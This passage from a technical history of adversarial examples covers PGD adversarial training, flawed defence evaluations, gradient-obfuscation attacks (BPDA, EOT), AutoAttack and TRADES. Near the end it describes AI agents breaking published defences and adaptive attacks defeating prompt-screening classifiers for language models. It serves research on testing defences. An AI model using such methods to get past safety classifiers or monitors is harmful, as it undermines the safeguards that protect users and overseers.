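In the example, one can check all four corners of the perturbation set. A small colour photograph, however, has 3,072 features, and its loss may have many local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss. An attack that increases the loss step by step may therefore stop at a local maximum far below the true maximum, which is why the earlier groups had linearised the problem.

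Mądry and colleagues examined how much this mattered by restarting PGD from many random points. The loss rose quickly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points per image for five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

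The runs ended at different peaks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the changes to the image were nearly perpendicular to each other. The loss dipped between peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. So PGD finds many different attacks on the same image, and they are about equally damaging.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures from its experiments that no attack using gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than projected gradient descent (PGD) does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such attack. The paper compares this with cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power. Nearly all of machine learning optimises with gradients, so gradient-based attacks included most of what people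 could try in 2017.

If none of 100,000 random restarts ends at an unusually high loss, then probably fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. But an attacker needs only one such point and doesn't have to find it by chance. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist.

All these runs maximise the same loss, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong label. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives an example with four classes, the first of them correct. An attack that produces the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) changes the label, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. Another that produces (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) leaves the label correct but has a loss of 1.35, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers it. The attacker can avoid this problem by maximising how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct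 one.

Mądry and colleagues tested a loss of that kind, taken from Carlini and Wagner, and found it no more damaging than cross-entropy. However, they still used PGD to optimise it. The test changed the loss but not the search method, so it supports the conjecture less than a test with an independent search method would.

### The training loop

Adversarial training with PGD puts the attack inside the usual procedure for training a network:

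1. Set the parameters θ to random starting values.
2. Draw a small batch of training images.
3. For each image, run PGD against the current parameters from a new random start.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked images, treating the attacks as fixed, and average it over the batch.
5. Change θ by a small step against this average, and return to step 2.

Mądry and colleagues computed the loss only on the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given the original images half the weight. One random start per image is enough during training, because each image gets a new one on every pass through the data. For MNIST, where ε was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, where ε was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of 2. Each update on CIFAR-10 therefore takes eight gradient computations per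 image instead of one.

Step 3 assumes that the attacker can treat each data point independently. Otherwise, a batch of images would not be enough to compute an attack. The assumption is slightly wrong when training networks with batch normalisation, because the values computed for one image depend on the others in its batch. At test time these networks normally use fixed averages, so the images no longer affect one another.

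### What Danskin's theorem permits

Step 4 ignores the fact that the worst attack changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when this is harmless. For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be the largest value of g over the perturbation set. The theorem requires that

- the perturbation set is compact, which for changes of at most ε per pixel it is;
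- g is differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in θ and δ.

Then, as the parameters start to move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), over every δ* that attains the largest loss.

If only one δ* attains the maximum, φ has a gradient equal to that of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, as in the rule Huang and colleagues had used. A small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

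Deep networks do not meet the second condition. Most contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, and many use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Both produce kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space, so training will almost never land exactly on one.

PGD also finds only a local maximum, not the δ* of the theorem. They respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The step then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to this region but may raise it elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack well short of the maximum can send the update in the wrong direction, and adds that people usually stop the search early anyway. *Adversarial Robustness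 Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although the training works in practice against the kind of perturbation it uses.

The remaining difficulty, an error in a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, went unnoticed for longer. According to the corollary, the gradient at any worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even when several attacks tie for worst. Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is false. Cevher, one of that group, teaches it with a one-parameter example in which the loss is g(θ, δ) = θδ and the attack δ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. At δ = 1 the gradient is 1, and a step against it moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss.

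No step could have lowered the loss there, since θ = 0 is already the best value, but a gradient step can also raise the worst-case loss where improvement is possible. Suppose that two attacks on an image cause the same loss, that the gradients with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) for the first attack and (−1, 1) for the second, and that PGD finds the first. A step of −0.1 times its gradient changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under the first attack falls by 0.5, but the loss under the second rises by 0.1, and so does the worst-case loss. Changing the parameters by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both attacks' losses by 0.1.

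The proof of the corollary contains a sign error. It shows that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient. Its conclusion that the loss must therefore fall when they move the opposite way is wrong, because the loss can rise in both directions when several perturbations tie for the highest loss.

Near-ties seem to be normal, because the 100,000 restarts found peaks that were far apart and similar in height, and Cevher shows measurements with the same pattern. This pattern makes PGD a credible attack, but it also undermines the uniqueness that the theorem needs. A near-tie is less serious than an exact tie, because a small enough step still lowers the worst-case loss. In the example, if the second attack caused a loss 0.05 lower than the first, a step half as long would leave the worst-case loss no higher than before.

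Training still seems to work despite these problems. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, although this was only the loss PGD could find, not the true worst case. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative that uses several attacks on each image to compute a better direction for updating the network. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

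Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat adversarial training as a game in which trainer and attacker take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. They prove that even with a linear classifier the alternation may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust. Dalvi's spam filter had gone back and forth in a similar way. The loop above changes the parameters only a little between attacks, so it isn't exactly this game, but adversarial training also failed to converge in the 2023 paper's experiments.

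### Robust networks have to be larger

A network can achieve a low worst-case loss only if it can represent a suitable boundary. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares of allowed changes around each point. A boundary that avoids all the squares may have to bend much more.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a tiny network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks classified unaltered digits well after ordinary training, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3 they gave every digit the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked digits fell.

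For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, each trained in three ways. These are the accuracies on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8:

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
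| standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.9 points on ordinary images but by only 2.1 points under 20-step PGD. Capacity clearly mattered, but these gains give no reason to think that width alone would have solved the problem.

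Training on FGSM failed completely at this ε, since PGD fooled both of the resulting networks on every test image. Both did better on FGSM examples than on untouched photographs, the sign of label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described. Adding the random step that Tramèr and colleagues had recommended for exposing such networks hardly changed their accuracy, so it didn't reveal the weakness. At smaller values of ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same changes as PGD, and training on FGSM is then reasonable.

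On CIFAR-10, PGD examples also transferred between ordinary networks better than FGSM examples did, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterated attacks transferred worse than single-step ones on ImageNet. FGSM examples computed on one ordinary wide network reduced the accuracy of an independently trained copy to 21.3%, and 7-step PGD examples reduced it to 0.0%. When both networks were trained with PGD, accuracy was 64.2% on transferred PGD examples and 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradient.

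### Results on digits and photographs

The main MNIST network was larger, with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. After PGD training the results were:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
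| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| strongest transfer attack | 95.4% |

No earlier defence in this history had kept a deep network near 90% accuracy against a white-box attack with many steps. Still, accuracy kept falling as the attack grew stronger. The strongest PGD test fooled the network on about 390 more of the 10,000 digits than the 40-step attack used in training. The peaks of the loss are similar in height, but for a digit near the decision boundary, a small difference decides whether the label flips.

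On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness "still far from satisfactory". They released the code for both networks and invited others to attack them. Later training methods have raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 considerably.

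The two values of ε aren't comparable. A change of 8 out of 255 is about 0.03, a tenth of the change allowed on MNIST, yet it lowered accuracy far more. Most pixels in a scanned digit are almost black or almost white, so a change of 0.3 leaves it clear which they were. Above 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

The MNIST network's accuracy dropped long before that. When Mądry and colleagues varied the attacker's limit, accuracy at limits below the training value of 0.3 was at least as high as at 0.3, but it fell sharply just above that value. The first-layer weights may explain why. The network used only three of the layer's 32 filters, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero for anything below it. If the threshold is 0.4, for example,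 a black pixel raised to 0.3 still produces zero, so the first layer removes the attack. A black pixel raised to 0.45 produces a nonzero output, and so would thousands of others across the test set once the limit passed the threshold.

Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers built these features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test digit. But thresholds do cast doubt on the adversarially trained network's good accuracy against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, an attack it had never trained for. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels far past the threshold, but the gradient through the filter is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack like PGD may not find which pixels to push.

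### Compared with feature deletion

Eleven years earlier, Globerson and Roweis had solved a min–max problem of the same form for linear classifiers. Set beside PGD training, their method, FDROP, looks like this:

| | FDROP | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | linear | deep network |
| Allowed change to one input | set K features to zero | move every pixel by at most ε |
| Attacker's allowance | separate for every point | separate for every point |
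| Loss | hinge loss, with a penalty on ‖w‖² | cross-entropy |
| Inner maximisation | exact, by finding the K largest contributions | approximate, by gradient steps from a random start |
| Outer minimisation | convex, so a solver finds the global optimum | non-convex, so gradient steps may stop elsewhere |
| Attacked loss on a given input | equal to the true worst case | at most the true worst case |

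When several attacks tie for worst, the corollary fails for networks, but FDROP can still be solved. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters, as FDROP's is. In that case, the gradient at any worst attack defines a plane that touches the worst-case loss and never rises above it. A single step against that gradient can still raise the loss, as it can for |θ|, but algorithms that use such planes, including the bundle method applied to FDROP, converge to the optimum.

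The last row of the table matters most to a defender. Any attack that PGD finds is a real attack, so its loss can't exceed the true maximum, but it may fall below it. PGD training therefore minimises a loss that may understate the damage. It can reduce this loss by making the network robust, or by making PGD fail, as one-step training had made FGSM fail. Many steps and random starts make the second outcome less likely but don't rule it out. FDROP's dual form instead bounds the damage from above, so a solver that stops too early makes the classifier look worse than it is. Methods that prove the robustness of networks later adopted the same approach.

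### The word "guarantee"

Mądry and colleagues often use the word "guarantee", writing that a small adversarial loss "gives a *guarantee* that no allowed attack will fool the network". This is nearly true by definition for the exact inner maximum. If the largest cross-entropy loss that any allowed change to an input can cause is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class always has a probability above one half, so the predicted label can't change. The average of this loss over inputs, ρ(θ), guarantees a little less. If ρ(θ) is 0.07, at most about 10% of inputs can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more, but some may.

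The statement doesn't hold for the loss that PGD reaches. In the two-feature example, the loss after one step is 0.55, and a defender who stopped there would conclude that the input was safe, but the true maximum is 0.93, and the label flips. Inferring that no successful attack exists because PGD found none requires the conjecture about gradient-based attackers, and even that covers only attackers who use gradients. The evidence for the conjecture comes from restarts and a limited set of other attacks. This is more evidence than earlier defences had offered, but Mądry and colleagues go further than this evidence when they say that it charts the way to "*guaranteed* robustness". The word "guaranteed" is justified for FDROP within its narrow setting, because sorting a message's contributions shows whether any K deletions can change its label.

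Showing that a network fails under PGD requires no conjecture, because each successful attack is an allowed change that produces a wrong label, and anyone can check it by running the network. The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at ε = 8 is therefore at most 45.8%, its accuracy under PGD. PGD found a successful attack for each of the other 54.2% of test images, although the network classifies most of these images correctly without an attack.

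## How defences are tested and which claims survived, 2018–2026

When PGD fails against a defended network, either the network is robust or its gradients don't give the attacker a useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, where the paper by Mądry and colleagues also appeared. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. The study found that seven relied on gradients that a standard attack couldn't use.

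Athalye and colleagues called these gradients obfuscated. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn gradients that misdirect a one-step attack, but here the design of the defence breaks the gradient regardless of training.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A defence shatters the gradient when it includes an operation that has no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose that a classifier computes the score

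3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9,

but first rounds both features to one decimal place. The input (0.60, 0.40) has a score of 0.5 and the true label +1, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. Raising x₁ from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing, because the rounded value is still 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never moves.

The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but pretending, when computing the slope, that rounding returns its input unchanged. The slopes are then 3 and −1, so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With steps of 0.04 the attack runs as follows:

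| Step | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.3 |

Steps 1 and 3 don't visibly change the score, but the attacker needs them to reach the next jump. The trick works for any preprocessing step whose output is close to its input, including JPEG compression and many ways of removing noise. For other operations, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that resembles the original. Athalye and colleagues named the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker must use the substitute only to compute the slope. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the network's output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

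A randomised defence might resize each image by a random amount, so a gradient computed at one size may be of little use at another. The attacker therefore draws many random sizes, computes the gradient for each and follows the average, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It works because averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the classifier's average output over those sizes.

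Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times, for instance to "purify" an image before classifying it. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, the gradient at the input is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs the purifier doesn't change, and optimising z instead of the pixels.

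### What happened to the nine defences

Athalye and colleagues measured these accuracies. They used an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255) for the CIFAR-10 defences, except cascade adversarial training, for which they used 0.015.

| Defence | Data | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding of pixels | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
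| compressing or reassembling the image | ImageNet | shattered, random | 0% |
| switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a purifier | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |

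Some of the original accuracy claims had been far higher, including 46% for PixelDefend. The designers of random resizing reported 32.8% under their best attack. They dismissed a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradients made it feasible.

Defense-GAN was the one defence of the seven that the attacks broke only partly. It replaces each digit with a similar one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version's search for replacements is imperfect and altered those digits, so the researchers used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

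Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone. The encoded network was less robust because it had been trained against a weak attack designed specifically for the encoding.

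Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for PGD training or the much more modest claims for cascade adversarial training. Their attacks fooled the PGD-trained network on many images, as Mądry and colleagues had said attacks would. The claims for PGD training held up because Mądry and colleagues had tested the defence properly and claimed no more than they had measured.

### Rules for a believable test

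Some test results can't be right, whatever the defence. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack isn't working as it should:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the parameters does more damage than one that uses them.
- Some images still get the right label when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
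- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" had reported such a sign. Examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%.

Athalye and colleagues also asked for a precise threat model, claims specific enough to test, and an adaptive attack designed after the defence was final. They rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, such as a cap of a few thousand steps, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. When a tester runs several attacks, an image should count as fooled if any of them succeeds, because the attacker is usually assumed to treat each input independently and so can choose a different attack for each image. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another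 fools images 31 to 70, each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%.

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and seven others, including Mądry and Goodfellow, collected advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They recommended plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change, which makes broken gradients easier to spot. They also warned that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

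### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all had been through such tests. The original testers had often reused an attack built against another defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

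One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately disrupts the gradient. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck.

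The new attack averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the plateaus. The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training, and the attack reduced this to 0.16%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 13.1% to zero. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

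The designers had also relied on transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy much below 50%.

*The Odds Are Odd*, another of the thirteen, tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input. It rejects an image if the noise changes the gaps between the predicted class's logit and the others by an unusual amount. This catches standard attacks for different reasons. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, and noise then shrinks the gap. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can undo it.

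An ordinary image has neither property, so Tramèr and colleagues made their adversarial examples imitate ordinary images. For a photograph of a dog, for example, they picked an unaltered photograph of a cat and used PGD to minimise the squared distance between the two images' logits. The resulting images always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it combined ten. When the attackers also averaged over the noise while optimising, the detector caught none, whereas its designers had claimed 71.4%.

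A third defence used a generative classifier, which scores each class by how well it can reconstruct the image. Its output was random enough that, when the same unaltered test image was submitted several times, it gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who sends the same image 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one error. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues had anticipated the problem in two of their own tests by also reporting results under a stricter criterion, which required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten.

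Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They said the tests had failed to show any benefit from these defences, but didn't claim that the ideas behind them were worthless. All the designers who replied to them accepted that the attacks worked.

### AutoAttack

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the result depends on who designs the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that researchers could get the evaluation wrong even when they tried to follow the 2019 advice. They proposed a fixed set of four attacks, AutoAttack, as a minimum test for every new defence.

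Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a bad choice can make the attack much weaker. The automatic versions start with steps of 2ε, twice the allowed change, to explore the perturbation set. At scheduled checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, they continue from the best point found so far.

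The two versions differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this is

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the true class's logit. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defence can't hide the gradient by making its logits larger. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

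Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. All four attacks have few settings, and Croce and Hein used the same values for every network. A network counts as fooled on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.

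They ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. These are the accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| automatic PGD, logit ratio | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| all four together | 44.04% | 88.50% |
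| previously reported | 47.04% | 89.62% |

The original claims largely held up, with small corrections of three points on photographs and one on digits. But the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues covers only attacks that use gradients, and the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST used none. This is probably because the MNIST network's threshold filters give a gradient of zero below the threshold.

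Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components and measured a lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.48% under automatic PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the logit-ratio loss, which is why a test needs more than one kind of attack. The network whose accuracy did not drop scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, against a published 52.81% that its designers had measured by running PGD from 180 starting points.

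Most of the claims that survived were about variants of adversarial training. For instance, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) trained a network against a fast ℓ2 attack. After each step, the attack shrinks the allowed distance if the image fools the network and enlarges it if not. They reported 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, and AutoAttack lowered this only to 66.44%.

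A proof guarantees that one MNIST network keeps at least 93.32% accuracy under any attack at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so any attacks that AutoAttack missed could lower it by at most another 0.64 percentage points.

AutoAttack can miss many more adversarial examples on unusual designs. It lowered the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to this defence reduced accuracy to almost zero. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network, but much weaker evidence for a defence with a new mechanism.

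RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, runs AutoAttack on submitted networks with the same data and limits so that their scores can be compared. It excludes defences that are random, have mostly zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because the test does not suit them. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the leaderboard can show the lower score. In 2026, Tekeste and colleagues still recommended standard suites like AutoAttack, together with strong adaptive attacks.

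The pattern recurred in 2024 with *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several resolutions of an image and several layers of a network, and reported high accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacks on their networks also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which seemed a sign of real robustness. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive attacks removed most of the claimed accuracy.

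Researchers can agree on what counts as a successful attack on an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that research on language models lacks this advantage, because harmful output has no exact definition and attackers aren't limited to small changes. Classifiers that screen prompts to language models have often looked robust when tested on fixed sets of attacks, then failed against attackers who adapted to the classifier.

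### AI agents as attackers

By 2025, published attacks had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Many others were never independently tested, partly because researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences. These agents are language models that can read files, write and run programs, and act on the results.

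One benchmark tests whether an agent can break existing defences. A search of more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code produced 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and the benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as clean exercises for students. The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on those images is less than half of what it was without an attack.

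Even a perfect attacker is unlikely to score 100% under that criterion. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, would narrowly avoid being counted as broken, because its 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack is just over half its 87.14% accuracy on unperturbed images.

In the March 2025 tests, the agents worked in four stages. The best one on real code, which used Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 implementations:

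| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| run the defence on an image | 31 |
| obtain gradients | 22 |
| carry out a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| extend it to PGD | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. But they also failed at the problem Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. One agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with the sum of the pixels, which gives no information about how to fool the classifier. When following the gradient did not fool the classifier, the agent never found the right fix.

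Scores rose within months. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported these results:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so a test on tidy code would have missed most of the difference. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. In the March tests, though, giving an agent the attack paper didn't help much. Carlini and colleagues caution that they sometimes ran a defence with settings that weren't the best for it, so a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the original claim was wrong.

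These results date from July 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared, so 37% probably understates what agents can now do. The claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated was about fixed procedures, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads a defence's code and revises its attack. *Claudini*, a 2026 paper by another group, reports that AI agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed the existing ones.

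## What has improved adversarial training and what limits it, 2018–2026

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. By 2024 the best network kept about 75%. Training still uses PGD to attack each image separately. Most of the gain came from a different loss function, far more training images and larger networks.

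### TRADES and the two sources of robust error

An attack can succeed for two reasons. Either the classifier already gets the original image wrong, or it gets the image right but some allowed change crosses the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two shares natural error and boundary error, so that

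robust error = natural error + boundary error.

PGD training uses a single loss for both accuracy on clean inputs and robustness, while TRADES gives each its own term. Suppose the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, the classifier's score is f(x), and φ is a loss, such as the hinge loss, that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative.

1. A natural error means that f(x)·y ≤ 0, so φ(f(x)·y) is at least 1. The average of this loss therefore can't be lower than the natural error.
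2. A boundary error means that some allowed x′ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. The largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over the perturbation set is then at least 1, for any positive λ.
3. The sum of the two averages is an upper bound on the robust error, and training can minimise it by gradient descent.

For many classes, the loss for one image becomes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

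The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalises differences between the network's predictions before and after the attack. The weight 1/λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will give up for stability. The two predictions are identical at x, so the gradient of the second term is zero there and the attack must start from a slightly shifted image.

These are the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD, split into the two kinds of error:

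| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

With the higher weight, TRADES made a few more ordinary mistakes than PGD training but left far fewer images that an attacker could get misclassified. AutoAttack later lowered this network's accuracy under attack from about 56% to 53%, still well above 44%. On a smaller network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with an ε of only 0.1, the same increase lowered ordinary accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

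### Cheaper training and two kinds of overfitting

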